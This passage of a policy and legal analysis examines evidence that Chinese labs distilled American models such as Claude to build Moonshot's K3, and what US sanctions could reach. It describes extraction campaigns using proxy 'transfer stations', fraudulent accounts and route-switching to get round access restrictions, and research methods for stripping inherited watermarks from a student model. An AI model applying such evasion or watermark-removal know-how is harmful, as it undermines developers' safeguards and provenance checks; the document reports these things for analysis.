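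That is strong evidence if an analyst tests only one passage, but testing half a million should produce about one false alarm. The calculation also assumes that each word is drawn independently, so a passage that repeats the same phrase twenty times can score high by chance.

Bessent didn't say whose watermark officials had found. Google's is the most likely, because Dathathri and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that Google had put a text watermark called SynthID into its Gemini chatbot. OpenAI said the same year that it had developed a text watermark but was still considering whether to use it. Washington says Moonshot copied Anthropic, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which describes how the company caught Chinese laboratories, doesn't mention a watermark. It does mention "behavioral fingerprinting", which means recognising suspicious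 patterns in customers' requests. An official could easily have confused this with watermarking in a briefing.

If a Chinese service's answers carried an American model's watermark at full strength, the most natural explanation would be that the service was secretly passing its customers' questions to the American model and reselling the replies. Distillation should usually leave a weaker watermark. The watermark could also appear innocently if a user pasted in watermarked text and the Chinese model quoted it back.

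### Whether a watermark survives distillation

A student model learns which words its teacher tends to choose, so it may pick up some of the teacher's preference for green words. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues tested this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). They had one Llama model write watermarked answers to instructions and trained another on them, varying how much of the training text was watermarked. They fed text to the student and checked whether its predictions leaned towards green words. With access to the student's weights, they could detect the training with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

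A trace this faint takes a lot of text to find. Suppose a student uses green words 27% of the time instead of 25%. In 200 words, that averages 54 green words instead of 50, and $z$ is only 0.65, which could easily be chance. In 20,000 words, it averages 5,400 instead of 5,000, and $z$ is 6.5.

Further training can also weaken the trace. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2024), Gu, Li and colleagues trained student models on text watermarked under three schemes. The students learned to produce watermarked text, but further training on ordinary text weakened the watermark in their output, and subtler watermarks took many more examples to learn. If a Chinese laboratory distilled Gemini early on and then trained its model on other material, little of the watermark might remain.

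The developer could also remove the trace on purpose. Pan, Liu and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025). In the first, the developer rewrites the teacher's answers to target the watermark before training on them. In the second, it works out the watermark's rules by comparing the student before and after training, then cancels them as the student generates text. Both methods removed the inherited watermark, and the second kept nearly all of what the student had learned. But the second works only while the developer controls the software that generates the text. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the correction and look for the trace. Chinese developers publish their weights, which makes their models unusually easy to check.

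So officials, with Google's help, could quite plausibly have found a real watermark in some Chinese models. They would still have to rule out ordinary web text as its source. A strong trace would be hard to attribute to web text, because one company's watermarked text is presumably a tiny share of what a developer gathers, but a weak trace could come from either web text or distillation. Finding no trace would prove little, because the developer might have distilled a model that has no watermark.

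### Models that call themselves Claude

In the loosest sense, a "watermark" is a Chinese model's claim to be an American one. The blogger ignacyr (2026) writes in *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* that K3 identified itself as Claude 15% of the time, and takes this as a sign that Moonshot trained it on Claude's outputs. The figure is weak evidence without the prompts used to produce it, because a model's answer to "who are you?" depends heavily on the wording and language of the question, and on whether the service has given it hidden instructions that include its name.

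Distillation can cause a model to give its teacher's name as its own, if the developer forgets to filter out answers in which the teacher names itself. But a model can also learn to do this from the web, which is full of text in which chatbots introduce themselves. In December 2023, users who asked Google's Gemini Pro its name in Chinese got the answer "Ernie", the name of a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu, but few people concluded that Google had covertly copied Baidu's model.

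"ChatGPT" is the weaker clue, because for years it was the most common name in chatbot text online. "Claude" is somewhat harder to explain this way, but it now appears a huge number of times in public code repositories, because Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, by default credits Claude as co-author when it saves changes to a project. A model trained on those repositories might well associate "AI that writes code" with Claude.

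### Shared style and shared mistakes

Language models have recognisable styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five models had written a passage. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and remained accurate after another model had rewritten or translated the text. Copyleaks, a company that sells AI-text detection, reported in 2025 that its classifiers attributed about 74% of the texts from DeepSeek's R1 to OpenAI.

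That is suggestive, but a classifier can only match text to the models it was trained to recognize. The result could be the same if DeepSeek's developers had trained on a lot of web text written with ChatGPT, or had hired people who used ChatGPT to write training examples. Copyleaks also tested Microsoft's Phi-4, which did not resemble OpenAI's models, so not all models share this resemblance.

Shared mistakes are a better clue in principle. If K3 repeated a false "fact" that otherwise only Claude produces, that would be hard to explain without copying. Ordinary mistakes are much less useful because unrelated models often share them. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that on one set of questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Better models' mistakes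 were more closely correlated, even when different companies had built them. An investigator would therefore have to show that K3 shares more mistakes with Claude than other models of its strength do.

### Account and traffic records

The best evidence comes from the companies' own logs. On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's capabilities through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

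Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. According to its post, the laboratories used proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts and replace any account that Anthropic bans. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. The three campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer.

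Anthropic used internet addresses, payment methods and request metadata (the information that accompanies a prompt) to link the traffic to companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems.

Anthropic says the prompts didn't look like ordinary work, such as a Moonshot employee using Claude to fix a program, which would break its rules without being distillation. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow skill. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Others asked it to answer politically sensitive questions in ways Chinese censorship would allow. It is hard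 to think of an ordinary business reason to ask for either in bulk.

The MiniMax case is the strongest, because Anthropic caught the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company using Claude only for programming might also switch to a better version, but the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans.

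Anthropic published counts and descriptions, but not the logs. It also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for export controls. This calls for some caution about the exact numbers, but the account is specific enough that there is little reason to doubt the campaigns took place.

A watermark would also miss some uses of Claude in training. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme so that the scores could guide the training of its own models. A model that learns only from the scores never trains on Claude's wording, so it would inherit neither a watermark nor Claude's style.

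OpenAI had made its own accusation eleven days earlier, in a memo to a House committee on China. Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters that OpenAI described accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways round its access restrictions and reaching its models through "obfuscated third-party routers". In the memo, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026). Just Security recounts that Microsoft's researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024.

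Anthropic made its largest accusation in June, in a letter to two senators. It alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts (Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). The alleged exchanges averaged about 640,000 a day and came two months after Anthropic had announced tighter checks on new accounts.

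### The September advisory

On 8 September the US government made the accusation itself. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting "billions of tokens" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies describe proxies called "transfer stations", premium subscriptions that teams of developers share, and software that switches to another route when an American company blocks one.

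The agencies' key claim for the dispute over K3 is that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train it. This supports Kratsios's July allegation and goes beyond Anthropic's February post, which could describe requests to Claude but not what Moonshot later did with the answers. The agencies' entry on Moonshot doesn't explain how they know this. They may have intelligence they can't publish.

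The advisory also contains mistakes that a reader can check. It lists a dozen American models that it says DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in late September. Neither could have helped train the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. Even if the agencies meant later updates of R1 and V3, both American models came out after the period they give.

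CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 American models in the Moonshot list. One appears twice, because "Nano Banana" is the nickname of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The list also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in 2025 under a permissive licence. Moonshot could download that model and train on its answers without using a false account or breaching OpenAI's terms of use. The agencies seem to have listed every American model that turned up in their evidence, without separating permitted use from the rest.

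This does not clear Moonshot or DeepSeek, but it makes the agencies' claims about which American models were used to build which Chinese ones less reliable than their general claim of covert access. The companies' records support that general claim. China's embassy called the accusations groundless, according to 观察者网.

The agencies advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, which comes close to watermarking. The stated aim is to make the answers less useful for training, but a company that recorded its alterations could later look for them in a Chinese model. An alteration that appeared nowhere else would be much better evidence of copying than a model that calls itself Claude.

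### What the traffic would cost at list price

Anthropic published the number of exchanges but not their length, so any estimate of their cost has to assume a length. The table below uses Claude Sonnet 4.5's list price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A "short" exchange has 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, about what a programming problem and its solution might need. It costs 3.3 cents. A "long" exchange has 20,000 tokens of input and the same amount of output, as when Claude works through a large project. It costs 9 cents.

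| Company | Reported exchanges | Cost if short | Cost if long |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | $5,000 | $13,500 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | $112,000 | $306,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | $429,000 | $1.2 million |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | $950,000 | $2.6 million |

The laboratories probably paid less, because they shared subscriptions and bought them in bulk. With a more expensive model such as Fable 5, which charges $50 per million output tokens, the output alone from 3.4 million short exchanges would cost $340,000.

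These are small sums for companies that train frontier models. They also bear on one of the agencies' arguments. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out "the true cost of the data" acquired by distillation. DeepSeek's payments for the exchanges Anthropic counted would have added less than 0.3% to that figure. DeepSeek may have bought far more from OpenAI, and the agencies may mean what the data would have cost to produce independently, which could be a great deal. But if they mean what DeepSeek paid, Anthropic's figures don't support them. (The $5.6 million is misleading for a simpler reason, which DeepSeek itself stated: it covers only the final training run and not the research that led up to it.)

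### How much distillation explains

The records are good evidence that Chinese laboratories distilled American models, but no one can tell from account logs whether that is why the Chinese models are good. Only Moonshot could test this, by training K3 again without Claude's answers and comparing the results.

The agencies nonetheless called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, not a supplement to it, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company might put a lot of effort into something that gives it only a modest advantage, particularly something this cheap. Kratsios had been more careful in his April memorandum, writing that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios).

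A low volume of exchanges doesn't rule out a large effect either. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 6.8 billion, or about 0.04% of the 15.5 trillion tokens on which Moonshot trained K3's predecessor, K2. But a developer can add distilled outputs at different points in training, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains. Most of the 15.5 trillion tokens taught K2 general knowledge of language and the world. A few billion well-chosen tokens at the end, when the developer is teaching the model to solve problems and use tools, can have an effect far out of proportion to their number.

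In its 2025 R1 paper, DeepSeek reported two ways of trying to improve the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, after training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and 72.6% after training instead on about 800,000 examples prepared with the much larger R1. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but the result shows how much a model can gain from distillation with fewer examples than Anthropic says Moonshot collected.

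Distillation worked this well partly because the student was small and the teacher much stronger. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found clearer limits in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. The results impressed human raters at first, but the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. On tasks that the training examples didn't cover well, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, and starting from a better base model helped more than adding examples. Moonshot had to build a strong base model of its own before training on Claude's answers could help it much.

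Several experts thought that officials were exaggerating. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he didn't think K3's performance "can be explained away by distillation", as Uren reports. OpenAI competes with Moonshot and has complained to Congress about distillation, so Ball had little commercial reason to defend K3. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) judged in *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* that distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree", and that Chinese laboratories were building good models in much the same way as American ones. He had met some of Moonshot's core team in China and admired them, which gave him a better view of their work but may also have made him more generous.

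On 22 July, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Bloomberg that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems at all (Axios). He is sometimes grouped with the doubters, but he was discussing only whether distillation had happened, and only from OpenAI's models, so his comment neither supports nor contradicts the claim about Claude.

Moonshot's explanation was that it had changed K3's architecture, and there is good evidence that it did. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* attributes K3's efficiency to a less computationally demanding form of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones), redesigned connections between layers, and using a smaller share of the model for each token. Moonshot had published two of these innovations as papers with code. It could not have taken them from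 Claude's answers, which reveal nothing about how Anthropic builds its models. But a better architecture mainly lets a developer get more out of its computers. The model still has to learn its skills from data, so Moonshot's explanation and Kratsios's accusation could both be true.

Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, the delay suggests that Z.ai couldn't easily replace the answers it got from American models.

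This comes from one anonymous source, who said "partly", and a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters could be late for many reasons. Z.ai still released another model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and says a new design lets the new model match others three or four times the size. A delay of some months would suggest that distillation saves Z.ai time, but not that Z.ai needs it to build good models.

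According to the same report, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computers overseas. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts that access. The forecast suggests that Claude's answers can't make up for a shortage of chips, though it doesn't measure how much Claude contributed to K3.

Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, makes a weaker claim than the agencies. Just Security quotes him as saying that theft by distillation is "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models. That description fits the evidence better than the agencies' "critical core".

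## What Treasury sanctions on a Chinese AI developer would prohibit

The Treasury would carry out Bessent's threat by adding a company to the list of "Specially Designated Nationals" that its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes. This step, called a designation, freezes the company's assets in the United States and bans Americans from dealing with it. That would hurt Moonshot, which sells its API abroad. But Moonshot has also given away its best-known product, K3, and anyone who already has a copy on their own disk can run it without dealing with Moonshot.

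### How a designation works

To start a sanctions programme, the President usually declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), then signs an executive order describing the conduct to punish. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) gathers evidence on people and companies that fit the description, other departments review it, and OFAC publishes the names. Targets get no hearing beforehand, because a warning would give them time to move their money.

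From then on, every "US person" who holds the company's property must freeze it. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under American law, and anyone physically in the country. The frozen property still belongs to the sanctioned company, but nobody may pay it out, sell it or use it. The holder must put any money into a separate interest-bearing account and report the freeze to OFAC within ten business days. "Property" includes contracts, unpaid invoices and copyrights as well as cash.

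Orders of this kind also forbid Americans from giving the company funds, goods or services, or receiving them from it. The ban on receiving has no exception for things that are free, so it could apply to models the company gives away.

OFAC extends these prohibitions to subsidiaries through its 50 percent rule. If sanctioned companies together own at least half of another company, Americans must treat that company as sanctioned too, even if OFAC hasn't listed it. For example, if Moonshot were sanctioned and owned 30% of a firm in Singapore, and a second sanctioned company owned 25%, the rule would cover the firm because their combined stake is 55%. The rule doesn't extend to a sanctioned company's owners, so sanctions on Moonshot would not block Alibaba, one of its investors.

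OFAC can make exceptions by issuing licences. A specific licence permits one applicant to do one thing, while a general licence permits anyone in a stated situation to act without applying. OFAC often uses general licences to give customers a few weeks to wind down their contracts. Just Security accepts that the Treasury would need wind-down periods and general licences to limit the harm to American companies.

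Violators can face civil penalties even for an honest mistake. The maximum for each violation, as set in January 2025, is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A customer that paid Moonshot $30,000 would risk a penalty of up to $377,700, and one that paid $1 million would risk up to $2 million. OFAC usually settles for much less, especially with companies that report themselves. Someone who breaks the rules wilfully can face up to 20 years in prison.

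Moonshot could ask OFAC to remove it from the list or sue in an American court. Judges defer heavily to the government in these cases and may read classified evidence that the company never sees, but they sometimes rule against the government. In 2021 a federal judge suspended an investment ban on the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi because the Pentagon had so little evidence that Xiaomi was a military company. The Pentagon had used a different list and law, but the case is a reason for officials to avoid errors like those in the September advisory.

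### What officials would have to find

Whether Bessent would need to prove theft depends on which law he used.

#### A new order under IEEPA

The President could declare a new emergency over distillation and define the punishable conduct however he liked. The order could target covert, large-scale distillation without mentioning theft, trade secrets or copyright. Courts almost never second-guess a President's judgement that an emergency exists. They are stricter about what he may do in response, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. But the statute expressly lists the power to freeze foreigners' property, so that ruling is little obstacle to sanctions.

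This is legally the easiest route. It would take a presidential decision, which Bessent's July statements did not mention.

#### The existing order on malicious cyber activity

Bessent's quickest route would be Executive Order 13694, which President Obama signed in 2015 and later presidents have amended. As printed in the Federal Register (2015), the order covered companies that knowingly used trade secrets "misappropriated through cyber-enabled means", if the misappropriation posed a significant threat to national security or the economy. Under that version, OFAC would have had to show that Claude's answers are trade secrets.

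President Biden widened the order in January 2025 through Executive Order 14144. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* notes that this removed the requirement that events be "significant". The amended order also covers intellectual property and confidential business information, not just trade secrets. President Trump kept these sanctions in June 2025 but limited them to foreigners, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Trump Administration Cyber Executive Order Revises Prior Administrations’ Requirements* explains. Moonshot is a Beijing company, so that limit would not protect it.

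OFAC would now have to find that Moonshot's conduct took place by computer from abroad, that it threatened American security or the economy, and that it misappropriated something on the list for gain. The first finding is easy if Moonshot did use false accounts, and courts generally leave judgements like the second to the executive. The third is still difficult if what was taken was Claude's ordinary answers, but much easier if it was hidden reasoning.

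OFAC might avoid the third finding, because since January 2025 the order has also covered foreigners who gain, or try to gain, unauthorised access to an American company's computers, if this poses a sufficient threat. Kratsios's allegation about Moonshot's methods of access fits that description better than it fits "IP theft". No court has considered whether distillation qualifies under either part of the order, but a designation on one of these grounds is plausible.

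#### The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act

The 2023 law on trade secret theft matches Bessent's language most closely and would be the hardest to use. The President must find that a foreign company knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, "significant theft of trade secrets" belonging to Americans, and that the theft poses a significant threat to the country. The law uses the criminal code's definition of a trade secret, so officials could not rely on a looser idea of taking a model's "capabilities".

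"Benefited from" could also reach a laboratory that knowingly bought hidden reasoning from the broker who had extracted it.

Once the President names a company, the law requires him to choose at least five of twelve penalties. These include a full freeze and limits on loans from American banks, so a company could avoid the freeze and still face serious restrictions. The President can waive the penalties in the national interest.

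The government first used the law in February 2026, against the Russian broker Sergey Zelenyuk and his firm Operation Zero. They had bought hacking tools that an insider stole from an American defence contractor. The tools were secret and the insider had copied the tools themselves, so the precedent would help the Treasury very little against distillation unless hidden reasoning was involved.

#### The 2026 distillation bills

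The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would remove the difficulty by making distillation itself grounds for sanctions. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the bill on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously that month.

In June, Huizenga offered the text again as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed model's capabilities without permission in order to build or improve another model. The developer must also have done one of the following:

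- got round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- used false or unauthorised credentials;
- broken terms that forbid training another model on the outputs.

Officials could infer the purpose from evidence such as the volume of requests, coordination between accounts, or a match between the traffic and another model's development schedule. The records Anthropic described in February would provide much of this evidence.

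The definition has no minimum scale and does not require secrecy. It could cover a French start-up that trained on Claude's answers from one account in its own name, so it goes well beyond what Bessent threatened. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that views the bill favorably, objects that the definition relies too heavily on terms of service. That seems right, because an American company could widen the reach of federal sanctions by rewriting its terms.

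The bill covers only closed models, so it would not apply to Moonshot's use of GPT-oss-20b, one of the models in the September advisory, because OpenAI published its weights.

Under the House text, the President "may" block an attacker's property. Senator Bill Hagerty's version, the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), uses "shall" but lets him waive the sanctions by certifying to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest. Just Security prefers "may", for the same reason it defends the vagueness of the April memorandum. The Senate waiver would leave some room for bargaining with Beijing, but the President would have to justify it in writing.

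Neither bill would produce sanctions quickly. The Commerce Department would have up to 180 days to decide who had carried out attacks, so if a bill were signed on 1 January 2027, the decision could take until 30 June. The Treasury could act in the meantime under existing powers, which neither bill would remove.

Huizenga wanted to attach his text to the annual defence authorization bill. On 6 October the House and Senate were still reconciling their versions, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). GovInfo, the government's publishing site, lists no action on Hagerty's bill since its referral to the Senate Banking Committee on 5 August. Both bills lapse on 3 January 2027 unless this Congress passes them first.

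### Whether a sanction can reach weights that are already public

A designation bans dealings with a company, but it does not ban the company's technology. To stop an American from using a copy of K3, the Treasury would have to argue either that Moonshot still has a property interest in the copy or that the American received it from Moonshot after the designation. Even then, an exemption that Congress wrote into IEEPA to protect the flow of information might apply.

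#### The informational-materials exemption

The exemption, known as the Berman amendment after Representative Howard Berman, bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added it in 1988, after officials had seized books and magazines from embargoed countries. The text on GovInfo includes an open-ended list of examples, such as publications, photographs, microfiche and tapes. A 1994 amendment added CD-ROMs and extended the exemption to any "format or medium of transmission".

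K3's weights could qualify under that wording. They are a file of numbers that anyone can copy, and a researcher can study them to learn how the model works. OFAC's regulations typically limit the exemption to materials "fully created and in existence" when the transaction takes place, and the weights were complete before anyone downloaded them.

The counterargument is that the statute's examples are all things people read, watch or listen to, whereas weights are mainly used to make a computer do work. OFAC has generally treated software as a product rather than as information. That position has some support from *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who sold chemical-engineering software to Iran. The court accepted OFAC's rule that materials must already be complete to be exempt. His software was not a finished work, whereas a downloaded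 copy of K3 is. The court also deferred to OFAC's reading of the statute, which judges have not had to do since a 2024 Supreme Court decision.

PolicyRisk's *Title 50 War and National Defense* shows that the exemption has a limit for technology under export controls. That limit applies only to exports, so it does not affect an American who imports K3 by downloading it from China.

No court has decided whether model weights are informational materials. The word "information" easily covers them, but a judge who considered the purpose of the exemption could reasonably doubt that it applies to them. Both distillation bills would block property "pursuant to" IEEPA and neither mentions published weights, so they would probably leave the question unresolved.

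#### The TikTok rulings

The closest case involving a Chinese technology company began in August 2020, when President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok. The Commerce Department then listed the transactions it would ban, including offering the app in app stores and hosting its data. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington and Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania each stopped the bans before they took full effect.

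The government argued that it was regulating business deals between companies, not the videos. Nichols rejected this because the exemption also covers indirect regulation, and losing access to the app would stop Americans from exchanging the videos. President Biden withdrew the order in 2021, before an appeals court ruled, so neither decision binds other judges.

The rulings would help Hugging Face if the Treasury told it to stop distributing K3. A ban on hosting K3's weights would be an indirect ban on importing them, and the Treasury could not avoid the exemption by calling it a restriction on hosting services. But the rulings don't settle whether the weights are information. TikTok carried videos, which qualify, so the judges did not have to decide whether the app's software did too. K3's weights are more like the software than the videos.

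Congress can also bypass the exemption, which limits only what a President may do under IEEPA. In 2024 Congress passed a separate law requiring TikTok's owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

#### The First Amendment

Users of K3 could also argue that the Constitution protects code. An appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The next year, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The order targeted what the program did, so the government had to meet a less demanding test.

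K3 is closer to the DVD program. Its weights are 2.8 trillion numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code, and the Treasury would say it objected to Moonshot's conduct, not to any idea expressed in the weights. Moonshot could not raise a First Amendment objection itself, because the Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

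American users have rights of their own, including a right to receive material from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the Post Office would deliver it. A university researcher who wanted to study K3's weights or publish a modified version would have a reasonable claim under that case, and a stronger one than a retailer that used K3 to answer customers' emails.

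#### Van Loon v. Treasury

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that OFAC could not sanction the "immutable" smart contracts in Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders can't tell who withdraws what. OFAC had designated the service, which North Korean hackers had used to launder stolen money. The contracts are programs on the Ethereum blockchain that their developers deliberately made impossible to change or delete.

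Six Tornado Cash users sued. The court reasoned that IEEPA lets the government block property, that property must be something a person can own, and that ownership involves being able to keep others from using it. Nobody could keep others from using the immutable contracts, so the court concluded that they were not property. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

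Moonshot resembles Tornado Cash's developers in that it cannot recall or switch off a copy of K3 that an American firm has downloaded. But it still claims legal rights in the weights, and its licence forbids large hosts to use them commercially without its agreement. A company that can sue to stop others from using something looks like its owner, even if it can't physically stop them. The court distinguished the immutable contracts from others that somebody could still control.

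However, Moonshot's claim to own the weights may be weak. An automated process produced them, and no American court has settled whether anyone can hold a copyright in such a file. If nobody can, Moonshot would have little power over a user who had never agreed to its licence, and *Van Loon* would apply much better. The Treasury would then have to argue that Moonshot owns the weights to sanction people for using them. *Van Loon* also binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so a judge in Washington could decide differently.

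Two examples, at least as useful as the ruling, separate published code from dealings with the sanctioned party. In September 2022, after GitHub had taken down Tornado Cash's code, OFAC issued guidance that Americans could copy the code, post it for others to view and teach from it, but could not send money through the service. In October 2024, the developers of Linux removed about a dozen Russian maintainers, citing sanctions compliance, but kept the code those maintainers had already contributed. Neither example is a court decision, and OFAC's guidance referred to viewing code, which is a more limited use than running it in a business.

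### If OFAC designated Moonshot on 1 March

If OFAC designated Moonshot on 1 March 2027 under the cyber order and issued no general licence, four American parties would be in quite different positions.

| US party | Position from 1 March | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Customer of Moonshot's API | Must stop using it and freeze any money owed | Settled |
| Firm that downloaded K3 earlier | Can probably keep running and modifying it | Inference |
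| Firm that wants to download K3 now | Should avoid Moonshot's own pages; an independent copy is probably lawful | Weaker inference |
| Host selling access to K3 | Must not pay Moonshot; a small host can probably continue, but a large one may be stuck | Ban on payment settled, the rest inference |

**The API customer** is the clearest case. Each request is a service that Moonshot provides, so the customer would have to stop the day sanctions took effect, whether it pays or uses a free allowance. If it owed $30,000 for the 2 billion output tokens it used in February, it would have to put the money in a frozen account and report it. It couldn't take a refund for unused credit, because that would also be a dealing with Moonshot. An exemption for "information" probably wouldn't cover the model's answers, since an answer doesn't exist until the customer asks for it. Reaching Moonshot's servers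 through a reseller would also be prohibited, because the ban covers indirect dealings.

**The firm that already has K3** sends nothing to Moonshot and receives nothing from it, so it can probably keep running the model, training it further and selling products built on it. The main risk is the argument that Moonshot keeps an interest in every licensed copy. Just Security predicts "hard questions" for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Cursor is one such firm. The firm should certainly stop dealing with Moonshot. It could not pay Moonshot's engineers for support, and even sending them a free bug fix might count as providing a service.

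**The firm that wants K3 now** has to consider where it gets the file. Downloading it from Moonshot's own website after 1 March looks like receiving goods or services from a sanctioned company, and the firm would have to rely on the informational-materials exemption to defend the download. Moonshot's Hugging Face page is also a problem for Hugging Face, because hosting a sanctioned company's account is a service to that company. Hugging Face would probably suspend the account before asking OFAC about it, as GitHub did with Tornado Cash.

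A firm could more easily defend downloading a copy that someone else had uploaded, because Moonshot would not be supplying the file and OFAC's 2022 guidance tends to support the firm's position. A cautious lawyer would still worry about the licence, because a new user who downloads the weights might be accepting terms from a sanctioned company. OFAC is unlikely to pursue a firm over that alone, but no published rule excludes the possibility.

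**The host** depends most on the licence. If its revenue is below the licence's $20 million threshold, it needs no separate agreement and pays Moonshot nothing. Its position is then similar to that of the firm that already has K3, though it is more visible to OFAC and earns money directly from selling access to the model.

If a larger host signed an agreement before 1 March, it can't pay Moonshot under that agreement, and can't renew or renegotiate it without a licence from OFAC. A host that hadn't signed one by then can't do so now. The sanctions might not forbid that host to run K3, but Moonshot's terms would, and the sanctions would stop the host from getting Moonshot's permission. The host could ignore the terms and keep selling access, perhaps arguing that nobody owns the weights. If Moonshot sued and won, it would need OFAC's approval to collect the damages.

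OFAC could settle most of these doubts with a general licence allowing Americans to download, run and host weights that Moonshot had already published, as long as they paid it nothing. That would fit the administration's stated support for open models. It would also leave American users of K3 largely unaffected, so Moonshot would lose its American API customers and its fees from large hosts but keep its influence over what American developers build on.

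## Other ways Washington could restrict Chinese models

In his post of 22 July, Bessent mentioned both sanctions and the Entity List. Treasury sanctions would stop Americans from dealing with Moonshot at all, whereas an Entity List entry would restrict only what people send to it. Officials have also discussed banning Chinese models as a risk to American supply chains, keeping them out of federal agencies, warning companies about them, and making American hosts liable for them.

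### What an Entity List entry does

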